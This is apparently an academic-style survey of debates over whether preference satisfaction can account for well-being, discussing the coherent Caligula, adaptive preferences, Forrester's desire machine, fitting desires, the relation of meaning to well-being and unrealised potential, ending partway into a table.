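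Sobel uses a similar idea to explain why people have reason to avoid future agony. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2020) explains that Sobel thinks anyone in agony dislikes it by definition, and that a reason a person will have later gives her a reason to prepare for it now. Street, by contrast, recognises only reasons that come from present desires. Shemmer objects that on Sobel's principle, a woman who loves ideas would have a reason to start working for a future self who will care only about money. The objection has less force against a theory of well-being. Even if the man facing surgery has no present reason to avoid Tuesday's pain, it could still make his life worse because of how much he will mind it.

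### The coherent Caligula

In 1999 the philosopher Allan Gibbard discussed an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula values torturing people for fun, and none of his other values or beliefs count against it.

Followers of Kant deny premise 1 in this case. They think that certain values, such as respect for human dignity, are part of being an agent, so nobody could be both perfectly coherent and committed to torture. Street sides with Hume, who held that reason does not dictate a person's ultimate aims. She accepts that the coherent Caligula is possible and that he would have a reason to torture. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) uses Street's own example of an organism that values only its own death to show how far her view extends. On her theory, the organism makes no mistake in valuing death and has a reason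 to eat a poisonous plant.

Many people find this view of Caligula repugnant. The blog post *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) summarises four replies from Street's article of the same name. She argues that real people are unlikely to have such perfectly coherent values, and that if we could imagine Caligula in vivid detail, his having a reason to torture would probably seem less counterintuitive. She adds that the rest of us do not share his reasons and can condemn him, and that we would be within our rights to stop him.

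The reply about actual human beings is a good reason not to assume that real torturers are coherent, but it does not affect an argument about a possible coherent torturer. The appeal to vivid detail is also less convincing here than it was for the grass counter. Rawls's details about the grass counter's intelligence and mathematical work make him easier to sympathise with, but a detailed picture of Caligula's life would have to include his victims. If Caligula is too alien for us to trust our sense that his life is going badly, we cannot trust a sense that it is going well either. Street's method can weaken the support for premise 3 but cannot show that the premise is false.

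Her other two replies are stronger. People can oppose Caligula as forcefully as they like without first proving that he has misunderstood his own reasons.

### Bad for him, meaningless or immoral

Premise 3, that the person's life is not good, can mean that it is not good for him, that it is meaningless, or that he lives immorally. The argument refutes a preference-satisfaction theory of well-being only if the premise is true in the first sense.

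Chappell's version of the Tuesday man supports the premise in the right sense, since intense suffering is clearly bad for a person. The case has little to do with meaning, because he could schedule his operations badly and still be a great composer. He also doesn't obviously do anything immoral, although if his preferences changed at midnight, one might ask whether he had wronged his Tuesday self.

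The grass counter does not suffer or harm anyone, but his life seems to lack meaning, as Wolf's theory implies. Bruckner can agree, because he says that a desire theory of well-being does not cover what is good from the standpoint of meaning. So the common reaction to the grass counter is weak evidence that counting is not good for him. It is better evidence against subjectivism about meaning, whose defenders have to explain the reaction in some other way.

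Caligula's life is clearly immoral. Bruckner accepts that if someone wants to push pedestrians in front of buses, he is better off when he succeeds, and that this is no objection to a theory of well-being. Bruckner's own condition would not exclude cruel aims either. He borrows Anscombe's example of a trapped Nazi who is about to die and wants to set up a mortar to kill Jewish people nearby. The man explains that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour this way. Readers are appalled, but they understand what he sees in it, so Bruckner's theory implies that success would be good for him.

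The horror people feel at that verdict may be entirely about the victims. When a tyrant dies old and contented, people complain that he got away with his crimes, which would make little sense if they thought those crimes had made his life go badly for him. An objective list theorist who regards virtue as part of well-being can say that the tyrant missed something important, but has to defend that claim on grounds other than the wickedness of torture.

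What the example of Caligula shows about meaning depends on which theory of meaning we accept. On Stevenson's theory, his life would probably have negative meaning, while on Frankfurt's it could be meaningful. Unless we already accept one of these theories, the example shows only that someone can get everything he coherently wants and be a terrible person, which few defenders of preference satisfaction would deny.

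### People who are torn

Everyone in these examples knows what he wants, but some people who don't know what they want also seem to live well. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, describe someone who is considering whether to have a child. Suppose it is a woman who would love to care for someone from the beginning of their life and is curious about what her child would be like. She also wants to sleep through the night and take holidays on a whim, and she worries that climate change would make the child's life miserable. She cannot decide which option would be better.

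Feldman and Hazlett call her ambivalent, by which they mean that she both wants to have a child and wants not to, and judges neither outcome better. A recovering addict who craves a drug also has conflicting desires, but she is not ambivalent, because she judges that it would be best to abstain.

A person can have conflicting desires and still have coherent preferences. Frank Jackson gives the example of wanting wine with dinner when there are logic exercises to mark afterwards. Someone in this position can still rank marking the exercises first, drinking the wine second and doing neither last. The woman has no such ranking. She prefers neither option, and she need not be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a small bonus to one option, such as a month's free childcare, would settle the matter, but she might still be just as torn. In that case she violates the axiom of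 Completeness.

Feldman and Hazlett argue that her desires still suit her situation. They hold that a desire is fitting, meaning that its object merits being desired, if and only if its object is good. Having a child would be good in some ways and bad in others, so it is fitting for her both to want one and to want not to have one. Beliefs are different, because a claim cannot be both true and false. If she wanted only to have a child, she would be overlooking the advantages of not having one.

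It might still seem that she ought to reach a verdict. Someone who is offered a delicious but poisoned éclair may have fitting desires on both sides, but she can easily judge that it would be better not to eat it. Feldman and Hazlett describe four situations in which it is reasonable to make no such judgement:

- The options seem equally good.
- There seems to be no fact about which is better, perhaps because the values involved, such as pleasure and health, cannot be measured against each other.
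- The question is too complicated for the person to answer.
- The choice would change her values, so she has no stable standard for judging it.

Being indifferent avoids the problem with Completeness only if a person finds the options equally good. In any of these situations, a person may have to act before she has made up her mind, for example by tossing a coin, and she will still be ambivalent afterwards.

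Frankfurt accepted that ambivalence is sometimes reasonable but thought it was never desirable for its own sake. He thought it better to be wholehearted, which means siding clearly with one of the conflicting desires. Feldman and Hazlett reply that taking a side might not end the conflict. If the woman dismissed her wish to remain childless as a fear of the unknown, she might still feel it, but as something alien to her. And if she is committed both to her independence and to continuing her family line, taking a side would betray one of her values. They accept that she will not get everything she wants, but point out that this is an ordinary part of life.

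They go too far when they conclude that emotional conflict is often worth seeking out and celebrating. Their example shows that a torn person may understand her situation better than a wholehearted one, but not that she is better off for being torn.

Street's theory has trouble with people who are more confused than this. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a customer who judges both that she ought to have soup instead of salad and that she ought to have salad instead of soup. On Street's view, judgements that conflict so directly are not genuine judgements, so they give her no reason to choose either dish. Yet both dishes are tasty and filling, and she seems to have some reason to choose each.

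Street can resolve many conflicts by giving priority to the judgements a person holds more deeply, much as Dorsey drops weaker judgements first. If a woman with a nut allergy wants a bowl of chili that contains nuts, her commitment to a long and healthy life will normally outweigh that desire. But this rule does not help the customer, who holds both judgements equally weakly. Greif argues that it also goes beyond what coherence requires. A smoker who cares more about his health than about cigarettes could still start from his enjoyment of smoking and give up his concern for his health. Greif thinks the smoker would still be valuing things, though badly.

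Lunch would presumably do the customer good even if she never sorted out her judgements about it. The woman who is thinking about having a child could also have a good life without completing her preferences, so full coherence does not seem necessary for living well. A preference theorist can accept this and rely on the preferences the woman does have. She surely prefers a healthy child to a sick one, and a childless life with friends to a lonely one. But these preferences do not settle whether she would be better off as a parent. She may come to love family life so much that she no longer misses her freedom, or become just as attached to her independence if she doesn't have a child.

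## Whether a life improves when desires are changed to fit it

The woman deciding whether to have a child may come to love whichever life she ends up with. Her preferences would then be satisfied either way, partly because they would have changed to suit her circumstances. A person who doesn't have what she wants can try to change the world, or she can change her desires. Someone else can also change them for her, as the gods did when they made Sisyphus eager to roll stones. If satisfied preferences are all that matters, changing her desires should do her as much good as changing the world.

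### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) calls preferences adaptive when people have adjusted their wants to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster criticizes the kind of utilitarianism that judges social choices by how far they satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour anyway. But Elster points out that the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them.

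The fox in the fable is wrong about the grapes, so a theory that counts only informed preferences can handle his case the same way as that of Ahmed and his train. In a preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton describes a harder case, in which the fox makes no mistake about the grapes but stops wanting them, or even comes to want not to eat them. According to Holton, Elster has two complaints about a theory that counts this as good enough. The first is that if people's preferences adapted to everything, any policy would satisfy them, and the theory would give no grounds for choosing one policy over another. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

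The complaint about policy shows that the theory would be a poor guide, but not that the fox is badly off. The other complaint is about his well-being, but the example makes it look stronger than it is. The fox is starving, so he presumably still wants food, and a desire theorist can say he is worse off because he doesn't get any. To test the theory, we have to imagine a fox who has also stopped minding hunger.

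Elster objects to only some adaptations. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train herself to want only what she can have, because she wants to be that sort of person. Elster calls this character planning and considers it rational. In the fox's case, a psychological mechanism changes his wants without his choice or awareness.

This difference is real, but it doesn't obviously affect how much good a satisfied preference does. Suppose a violinist injures her hand and gradually comes to love teaching more than she ever loved performing. She never planned the change, and it would not have happened without the injury, yet teaching seems as good for her as for anyone else who loves it. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, but argues that if they are, the adaptation itself cannot be the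 reason. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) replies to him with an account of what makes some of them irrational.

Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from her standpoint at one time in her life and unobjectionable from her standpoint at another. At twenty, the violinist might have dreaded becoming a teacher, but at fifty she is glad she became one. Both standpoints count on Terlazzo's view, but someone deciding whether to undergo such a change still needs to know which one to take.

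### The desire machine

In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines a device that takes adaptation to its limit. Neuroscientists perform a minor operation that makes you want everything that happens. You go back to the real world, where nothing frustrates you any more, but you also lose any motive to change things and sink into what Forrester calls "a pitiable lethargy".

Unlike Nozick's experience machine, which simulates a world that fits your desires, this machine changes your desires to fit the real world. Desire theorists therefore can't object that you don't get what you want, as they can with Nozick's machine. You also enjoy what happens, so hedonists can't object either. Forrester thinks this change would clearly not be good for you, and he is considering only your own well-being, not the people who might have needed your help.

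He treats the machine as an extreme case of the ordinary way desires change. Children stop wanting to be astronauts, and new parents acquire desires they never had. If some of these changes are better than others, a desire theorist needs a standard for judging them. The natural place to look is the person's own desires, but those differ before and after the change.

Suppose she uses the desires she has now. A woman who wants coffee every morning is less likely to make it once she stops wanting it, so her present desire counts against losing that desire. The same goes for almost any desire, because wanting something tends to make a person bring it about. By this standard, nearly every change of desire is a mistake, and adults should never have given up the ambitions they had as children. (Forrester slightly overstates this, since a smoker may already want to be rid of his craving. But few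 five-year-olds want to lose interest in space.)

Suppose instead that she uses the desires she would have afterwards. If she could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking, each would favour the future in which she has it. Her chances of satisfying each desire break the tie. She can easily take up woodworking and will almost certainly never reach Mars, so she should acquire the desire to take up woodworking. But if it is better to have desires that are easy to satisfy, it is best to have desires that the world has already satisfied, which are the ones the machine provides.

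### Rules for changing desires

A desire theorist might try to avoid the machine by requiring a person's desires to change coherently. Forrester considers five rules:

- Do not want something and also want its opposite.
- Do not want something you know to be impossible.
- If you want one thing and you want another, want both together.
- Want the means to your ends.
- Do not want something while wanting not to want it.

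These rules can be disputed. The woman who both wants a child and wants not to have one breaks the rule against wanting opposites, but her desires seem to suit her situation.

Forrester adapts the idea of reflective equilibrium, which philosophers often apply to beliefs. A person reaches it by adjusting her beliefs to one another until no tensions remain. He considers the proposal that a change of desire is rational if and only if it brings her desires closer to a similar state. Small adjustments that grow out of her existing desires could pass this test, but the machine's changes would not, because it replaces her desires wholesale.

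Forrester has three objections. One is that desires have no equivalent of observation. When people revise their beliefs, what they see and hear keeps supplying new material and ties the result to the world, but it is unclear what would do this for desires. Dorsey has suggested that people's judgements about a life they have lived could do so. Forrester replies that someone who had lived in the machine would judge that life excellent. Each person has also lived only one life, so would have only one such judgement to go on.

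He also objects that judging desires by their coherence gives the wrong result in ordinary cases. An adult's desires are too different from those she had at five to be a more coherent version of them, but there was nothing wrong with growing up. Conversely, Stalin's new desire to send his enemies to Siberia was wrong, even though it fitted well with his other desires.

Someone with no desires at all would also be coherent. Each of the five rules either forbids a desire or requires a further desire if you already have one, so a person who wants nothing cannot break them. Someone who is indifferent between all options also satisfies the axioms of decision theory. Her ranking is complete and transitive, and an observer could represent it by giving every outcome the same utility. Yet most people would think it better for her to start caring about something.

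A desire theorist can agree that she should, because she would then have desires to satisfy. But this assumes that people benefit from gaining new satisfied desires, the same assumption that made the machine look attractive. The machine's customers would also pass the coherence test after the operation. They would want whatever happens, and their desires would be consistent because actual events never contradict one another.

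Forrester's remaining objection is that the rules concern only whether a person should enter the machine, and do not imply that life is worse inside it. Someone who had spent her whole life there would never have abandoned any earlier desires, and on a desire theory she would be better off than almost anyone outside. In another paper, Dorsey develops a theory that separates what people ought to do from what would make them better off. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, quotes his example of Faith, an Air Force pilot who could become an astronaut and has long wanted to. She could instead take a pill that would make her content to stay on Earth. Dorsey thinks she owes it to herself to become an astronaut. That seems right, but Forrester asks what could make it right, especially for a subjectivist, if not that Faith would be better off.

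### Counting only the desires a person already has

Brian Barry suggested in 1989 that a desire theorist could be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) calls this the reactive view, and calls the rival view, that people benefit from acquiring new satisfied desires, proactive. A reactive theorist can say that the machine does its customers no good, because it satisfies none of the desires they had before using it.

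This view is also plausible in smaller cases. Parfit imagines an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. Every morning the addict wakes with a very strong desire for another injection and can have one at once. If people benefited from having more satisfied desires, a friend who got you addicted would be doing you a favour. Christoph Fehige asks whether we would do Kate a favour by painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her wish it were red.

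But people sometimes seem to benefit from new desires. Dietz gives the example of introducing a friend to a hobby they come to love. He also points out that death seems bad for a newborn baby or a heartbroken lover, even if neither has any desires about the years they would lose.

The reactive view is also hard to state. Suppose someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, it seems she would now benefit from getting the book. So the view has to count her new desire when someone gives her the book, without implying that the hypnotist benefited her by creating that desire.

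Fehige's solution is that frustrated desires are bad for people but satisfied ones are never positively good. On this view, creating a desire and then satisfying it makes the woman neither better nor worse off. But the view is also extremely pessimistic. If each frustrated desire counts as −1 and each satisfied one as 0, a life with ten thousand satisfied desires and one frustrated desire scores −1, which is worse than never having lived.

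Dietz finds serious problems with the other solutions too. If the theory excludes desires formed in the wrong way, the woman gains nothing from the book even after she wants it. If it excludes future desires, it cannot easily explain why it is good for a person to save for an old age she doesn't yet care about. Idealising her desires doesn't help, because if she acquires the desire for the book, a fully informed version of her later self may well have it too.

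Dietz finally proposes that a desire counts except from the standpoint of someone deciding whether to create it. The hypnotist could not then claim to benefit the woman by making her want the book, but a bystander who knew about the hypnosis could benefit her by ordering a copy. This is ingenious, but it means that how well her life goes depends on who is judging it and when. The bystander would also have to regard the hypnosis as good for her. Similarly, the neuroscientists' neighbours could justify the desire machine by the desires it would create, even though the neuroscientists themselves could not.

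### Which self's attitudes count

Other subjectivists give the present self less authority. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, discusses a philosopher who can teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. Bykvist also describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. More information won't always resolve such conflicts. A person may want to be honest in the future even if she later stops caring about honesty, so learning that she will stop caring won't necessarily change what she wants now.

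Bykvist uses a grid of numbers to show that two attractive principles conflict. He doesn't name the lives in the grid, but suppose a woman can live in a city or a village. A positive number means she likes a life, a negative number means she dislikes it, and 0 means she is indifferent to it.

| | Her attitude to city life | Her attitude to village life |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives in the city | 0 | −2 |
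| If she lives in the village | 8 | 6 |

Suppose a woman prefers city life to village life wherever she lives, but would be indifferent to city life while leading it and would like village life while leading that. If a life is good for her exactly when she would like it while leading it, then village life is good for her and city life isn't. In that case, city life can't be the better of the two for her, even though she always prefers it.

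Bykvist gives up the principle about preferences. He compares her attitude to city life if she lives in the city (0) with her attitude to village life if she lives in the village (6), and concludes that the village is better for her. On his view, what she would think of a life she isn't leading doesn't matter.

Another of his cases makes this more convincing. If a woman led one life, she would detest it and the alternative equally, at −20 each. If she led the other, she would love both equally, at 20 each. Either way, she has no preference between the two lives, yet it would surely be better for her to lead the one she would love. Her preferences are coherent in both lives, but they do not show which is better for her.

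This is a strong argument against relying on preferences alone, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to reject the desire machine. Suppose a woman would rate her ordinary life at 6 while living it, and her life after the operation at 9 while living that. Bykvist's comparison favours the operation and gives no weight to her present horror at the idea. Forrester cites Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) for a principle similar to the one that leads to the machine.

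Bykvist says his theory does not settle what to think about creating new desires. He also assumes that the attitudes he compares are rational, autonomous and authentic, so he could refuse to count attitudes produced by an operation. But then he would face the same difficulty as anyone who denies that the hypnotised woman benefits from her book. Moreno (2025) argues in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* against a related principle of Bykvist's about well-being at particular times, and tries to explain why it still seems plausible.

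Some subjectivists may accept that the machine is good for people. Jacob Barrett defends adding up satisfied desires even when people gain or lose desires. Someone who takes this approach could say that people recoil from the machine because they judge it by the desires they have now, just as some hedonists explain away the reluctance to enter Nozick's tank. This explanation is somewhat plausible, but it would also discredit the reluctance to take Parfit's drug, and it would lead few people to view addiction more favorably.

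### Weighting desires by how fitting they are

Forrester's own remedy is to stop treating all desires as equally correct. Like Feldman and Hazlett, he thinks a desire is fitting when its object merits being desired, because to desire something is to represent it as good. He adds that fit comes in degrees, and he proposes that a satisfied desire adds more to a person's well-being the more fitting it is. If s is the strength of each satisfied desire and f is how fitting it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

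well-being = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Forrester gives no figures, but suppose a woman has two satisfied desires, to raise her daughter well and to play the cello. Each has a strength of 10 and a fit of 0.9, so her well-being is 2 × 10 × 0.9 = 18. After the operation she has four satisfied desires for whatever is happening around her, each with a strength of 10 and a fit of 0.2. Her well-being falls to 4 × 10 × 0.2 = 8. If fit made no difference, it would have risen from 20 to 40.

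The result depends on how many desires the machine creates. Each new one adds 2, so ten would bring her to 20, more than she had before. The machine makes people want everything that happens, which is far more than ten things. Forrester says the weighted total would clearly still be lower, because the customers would want every injustice in the world and would never pursue a project. But he also allows that satisfying an unfitting desire can do a person some good, and enough small benefits will outweigh any large one. To be sure of his conclusion, he would have to give most of the new desires a fit of zero or less, or limit the total that such desires can add.

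Taking an average instead of a total would avoid the problem with the number of desires but create another. The woman's two original desires contribute 9 each. If she also came to love gardening, with a strength of 10 and a fit of 0.8, that desire would contribute 8 and her average would fall to about 8.7, although nothing in her life had got worse.

Despite these difficulties, the idea of fit helps explain when adaptive preferences benefit a person. The violinist's new love of teaching does her good because teaching is worth wanting, however she came to want it. There is nothing wrong with ripe grapes, so the fox gains little from his new desire to avoid them.

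A subjectivist about well-being would have to give up the claim that a person's own attitudes fully determine what is good for her. Forrester defended a desire theory in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (2023), and he presents his new theory, from a year later, as only a partial departure from subjectivism. On the new theory, nothing benefits a person unless she wants it, so the theory still meets the alienation constraint. What is fitting to want can also vary between creatures. For example, it is fitting for Forrester's dog to want dog food, but not for Forrester.

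But a person's other desires cannot be all that makes a desire fitting for her, because the machine would change those as well. *Desire's Own Reasons* proposes that a desire is correct when satisfying it would satisfy the person who has it. This ties the standard more closely to the person, but the machine's customers find everything satisfying, so their desires would presumably count as correct. Forrester needs a standard that the machine does not change, such as facts about human nature or about the value of the things people want. He does not say which facts these are, so he still owes much the same explanation as Wolf does about objective value.

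A theory with such a standard could also count against people whose desires no machine has changed. The grass counter came by his desire naturally and has never wanted anything else. But if counting grass has a fit of 0.1 for him, it does him only a tenth of the good that Rawls's definition would allow, and making his desire more coherent or better informed would not change this.

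## Whether meaning is a separate good or a part of well-being

Forrester's theory implies that counting grass does the grass counter little good. A defender of preference satisfaction might reply that Forrester confuses well-being with meaning, and that the man's life goes well for him but lacks meaning.

Her reply works only if meaning is not part of well-being. If it is, a man who gets everything he coherently wants but leads a meaningless life is missing something that is good for him, and her theory of well-being is false. If meaning is a separate good, her theory could be true and his life could still fall short of a good one. *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (Masny 2025) attributes a view of this second kind to Wolf, on which the overall goodness of a life depends on both the person's welfare and how meaningful the life is.

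The defender needs to show that a person can lack meaning without being any worse off, not just that meaning and well-being are different things. Woodard (2017), in *What Good is Meaning in Life?*, reports that most philosophers who write about meaning think it does not reduce to any other value. But he points out that a distinct value can still contribute to well-being, and he reads both Wolf and Metz as saying that meaning does. Friendship, for example, is distinct from well-being, yet a lonely person may be worse off for lacking it.

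### The deflationary challenge

Some philosophers doubt that meaning and well-being are separate values. Ben Bradley voiced this suspicion in 2015, and Hammerton develops it in *Well-Being and Meaning in Life* into what he calls the deflationary challenge. Subjectivists about well-being and subjectivists about meaning both appeal to pleasure, satisfied desires or satisfaction with life. Objectivists about either one list knowledge, love, beauty and achievement. Wolf's theory of meaning closely resembles hybrid theories of well-being, on which people benefit from enjoying or wanting things that are worthwhile. Bradley suggests that someone who worries that her life lacks meaning may really be worried that it lacks an important part of well-being.

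Theories of meaning and theories of well-being share a list of goods, and both say these goods are worth having in your own life for their own sake. The second similarity matters because theories can list the same goods but value them differently. A moral theory, for example, might list truth, beauty and virtue as good things for the world to contain. Hammerton thinks the best explanation may be that theories of meaning and of well-being describe the same thing.

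If meaning is part of well-being, a defender of preference satisfaction cannot be a subjectivist about well-being and an objectivist about meaning. She would have to say that the grass counter's life is meaningful or admit that he is badly off.

The parallel is weakest for theories that base meaning on the good a person does. Hammerton compares them to the view that well-being consists in worthwhile achievement. But *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life* (Smuts 2013) counts good effects toward meaning even when the person neither intends nor knows about them, so Sisyphus's life gains meaning if his stone happens to frighten away vultures. Sisyphus achieves nothing by this, and it is hard to think of a theory of well-being on which it makes him better off.

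### Attempts to separate meaning from well-being

Smuts argues that meaning is separate from well-being, using the example of Achilles, who knew that he would die young and famous if he fought the Trojans, and live a long, happy and obscure life if he didn't. He fought, and Smuts thinks it can be rational to care more about the meaning of one's life than about one's welfare. He explains people's reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine in the same way. Perhaps they would be just as well off in it, but they also want their lives to mean something. This suggests that well-being depends only on a person's experiences, while meaning depends on things beyond those experiences.

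Hammerton responds by imagining that scientists take you from your bed and plug you into the experience machine without your noticing, then give you the same experiences you would have had at home. Your family never recovers from your disappearance. Hammerton thinks your life would have gone better for you if the scientists had left you alone, but anyone who bases well-being on experience has to deny this. The family's grief may influence this reaction, though the kidnapping would still seem bad for a victim with no family. A desire theorist can agree with Hammerton, since the victim presumably wanted real friends and a real job.

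Smuts has another argument besides this division. He observes that people disagree about whether life in the machine could be high in well-being, while hardly anyone thinks it could be meaningful. If the two concepts were identical, he argues, people should be equally sure about both. The kidnapping case does not undermine this argument, but the argument proves little, because someone can be sure that Superman flies and doubt that Clark Kent does, although they are the same man. Smuts himself accepts that the lives high in meaning might be exactly the lives high in welfare.

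Metz argues that pleasure by itself can add to well-being but never to meaning. Hammerton illustrates this with two people who spend their lives alone, eating junk food and watching old sitcoms. One enjoys the snacks and the melodrama slightly more, so her life is slightly better for her but no more meaningful. Stephen Kershnar pointed out that meaning could still be the same thing as the parts of well-being other than pleasure. In *Meaning in Life Does Not Exist...*, a later reply to Metz, he still denies that meaning is anything beyond the standard kinds of value.

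Metz's better argument is about sacrifice. A patriot who dies fighting for her country's independence seems to gain meaning, but she would apparently have been better off living longer. Metz treats Van Gogh's fame after his death as a similar case. Hammerton replies that, on several theories of well-being, the patriot and Van Gogh can gain well-being too. If the patriot wanted independence more than anything a longer life could offer, a desire theory implies that dying for it was best for her. Van Gogh's fame can count as good for him on the same theory, since he presumably wanted people to appreciate his paintings, and eventually they did. An objective list theorist who counts moral excellence as a good can say that the patriot gained a great deal of it. Hammerton adds that she also gave up the meaningful things she might have done later, so her death could have reduced the meaning in her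 life as well as her well-being.

The reply about desire runs into a problem with self-sacrifice. As Smuts notes, desire theories seem to make self-sacrifice impossible, because someone who does what she most wants always acts in her own interest. Many preference theorists avoid this result by counting only preferences about a person's own life. But then the patriot's desire for national independence does not count towards her well-being, and Metz's contrast applies again. For these theorists, his argument looks sound, and they most need to treat meaning as a separate good.

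The argument is less secure against objectivists. Metz (2014), in *Meaning as a Distinct and Fundamental Value*, describes a man who volunteers to head his department and sits through dull meetings so that his colleagues can do worthwhile research. Metz thinks the man gains some meaning by giving up objective goods. An objectivist might say that he has merely exchanged research for virtue, so Metz adds a passenger who gives up her seat in a lifeboat and drowns. It would be strange to tell her that she was gaining more well-being than she lost. An objectivist who puts enough weight on virtue can still say this, but few people would believe it unless they were defending a theory.

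Woodard considers a structural difference between meaning and well-being, which is that in ordinary thinking a life cannot have less than zero meaning, whereas well-being can keep falling as suffering increases. This would also set meaning apart from every other value, since injustice and ugliness can get worse without limit too. Meaning would then look less like a value and more like mattering, since good and bad things can both matter. Metz instead allows negative meaning, as in blowing up the Sphinx for fun. That makes meaning look like a value again, but also more like the values we already recognise. Woodard therefore explores the possibility that meaning is valuable only for what it leads to. If he is right, the grass counter is worse off for lacking meaning only if he also misses something it would have led to.

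Kauppinen accepts the resemblance between the theories and makes meaning one part of well-being, alongside pleasure. Hammerton objects that calling Kauppinen's ingredients "meaning" adds nothing, because worthwhile achievement and the shape of a life already appeared in theories of well-being. This objection is about whether the word is useful. If achievement is part of well-being, whatever it is called, someone who achieves nothing is worse off.

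### Adding up the same goods differently

Hammerton proposes that meaning and well-being come from the same goods, such as love, knowledge and virtue, but differ in how these goods combine. The meaning of a life depends only on their total quantity, while well-being also depends on how evenly the person's life is spread among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for the deflationist view that meaning reduces to objective well-being, but he doesn't hold that view, and his paper sets out the case for it in order to answer it.

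The idea that balance matters comes from Thomas Hurka, who argued in 1987 that a well-rounded life can be better than a narrow one containing more good overall. Hammerton imagines a moral leader who has little time for friends, learning or art, and a less remarkable woman who does moderately well at all of these. Even if both lives contain the same total good, he thinks the second is better for the person living it. But he sees no reason to call it more meaningful, because people want their lives to make a mark on the world, and the size of that mark does not depend on balance. Leonardo da Vinci's life was far more varied than Einstein's, but the variety does not seem to have made it more meaningful.

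Hammerton gives an example with two goods but no formula. Suppose the goods are love and knowledge. One woman has 5 units of each, and another has 3 of love and 8 of knowledge. Hammerton also suggests that each further bit of imbalance does more harm than the last, so let the penalty be a tenth of the square of the gap:

meaning = love + knowledge

well-being = love + knowledge − (knowledge − love)² ÷ 10

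The balanced woman has 5 + 5 = 10 units of meaning. She has no gap, so her well-being is also 10. The scholar has 3 + 8 = 11 units of meaning, but her gap is 5, so her penalty is 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 and her well-being is 8.5. The scholar's life has more meaning than the balanced woman's but less well-being.

The formula also creates a difficulty, because a discovery can make the scholar worse off even if she loses no love. Once the gap exceeds 5, another unit of knowledge adds 1 to her total but more than 1 to her penalty. Hammerton calls such cases more controversial and takes no position on them, but he could avoid them only by limiting how fast the penalty grows.

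Hammerton applies the proposal to Charles Darwin, who told a daughter that if he could live again he would read some poetry every day. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought nobody could wish that Darwin had spent less of his short working day on science. Hammerton thinks Rashdall was right about the meaning of Darwin's life and Darwin was right about his own well-being. At Oxford, Derek Parfit edited a student magazine, wrote poetry and played jazz trumpet. He later gave up almost everything except philosophy, and he and his partner took two holidays in 35 years. Hammerton thinks this made Parfit's life exceptionally meaningful but worse for him. In a shorter piece, *The Good Life Paradox*, Hammerton suggests that a balanced life with 98 units of good would be better for a person than a purely intellectual one with 100.

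A preference theorist would say that Darwin lacked something he wanted, since he missed poetry, but that Parfit's life may have gone very well for him if he wanted little besides philosophy. Hammerton says that many people would find something repulsive in living as Parfit did, but they may be making the mistake Parmer warns about, which is to imagine the life as their own.

Hammerton's reason for ignoring balance also has a gap. A woman could acquire enormous knowledge, share it with nobody and burn her notes. Under his rule, her life is very meaningful, although she has made no mark on the world.

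Even if the proposal succeeds, it doesn't help the defender of preference satisfaction. Hammerton assumes that there are several goods and that at least some of them are objective. Since he counts the same goods towards both meaning and well-being, a life with no meaning contains nothing that could produce well-being, except perhaps pleasure, which he allows might count only towards well-being. The grass counter's afternoons would be good for him only to the extent that he enjoyed them. The theory allows for a meaningful life that goes badly, but the defender needs it to allow for a meaningless life that goes well because the person gets what he wants.

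### Unrealised potential

A life might also fall short because of what never happened in it. Sophie Germain, a French mathematician of the early nineteenth century, had close relationships and important achievements, but the École Polytechnique would not admit women, and other mathematicians regularly ignored her work. In *Wasted Potential*, Masny (2022) finds her life both heartening and tragic. He explains this with his Dual Theory, on which how good a life is for the person living it depends on both her well-being and how far she realises her potential. He uses "well-being" only for the good and bad things a life actually contains, and takes no position on whether meaning matters too.

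Masny defines a person's potential as the highest well-being she could have had without a significant change to her own constitution. It does not depend on what she believes she could do or on how easily she could have done it. Sophie Germain had unrealised potential even though prejudice put greater success well out of her reach. To judge how good a life is overall, Masny prefers to subtract unrealised potential from well-being. He thinks that if Germain had had a sister with the same well-being but no great gift for mathematics, the sister's life would have been better overall, because she would have wasted less potential.

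In *Not Living My Best Life*, Fletcher (2024) thinks ordinary theories of well-being can explain the mixed reaction to Germain. People judge that her life went well but could have gone much better. The fact that it could have gone better is a reason for regret, but it does not make her actual life worse. Fletcher adds that the Dual Theory combines both factors into a single score, so it is no better at preserving the ambivalence that Masny wants to explain.

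Masny anticipates this explanation and rejects it using the example of Billy, a boy who rarely leaves the house or talks to anyone but is growing attached to his brother. Billy's life sounds poor until you learn that he has a severe cognitive impairment and that this bond is probably as good as any he could have. Masny thinks his life then seems less bad for him, although you have learned nothing new about how much well-being it contains. But you may only have changed your mind about how well Billy is doing given his circumstances, not about how good his life is.

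Fletcher tests the theory with a woman called Megan, who lived before anyone had invented soccer. Nobody knew it, but she could have been the greatest player of all time. Her twin, Twegan, had an equally good life but lacked the talent. Their friend Fregan had slightly more well-being than either. Fletcher gives them these illustrative figures:

| | Well-being | Highest possible | Unrealised | Overall |
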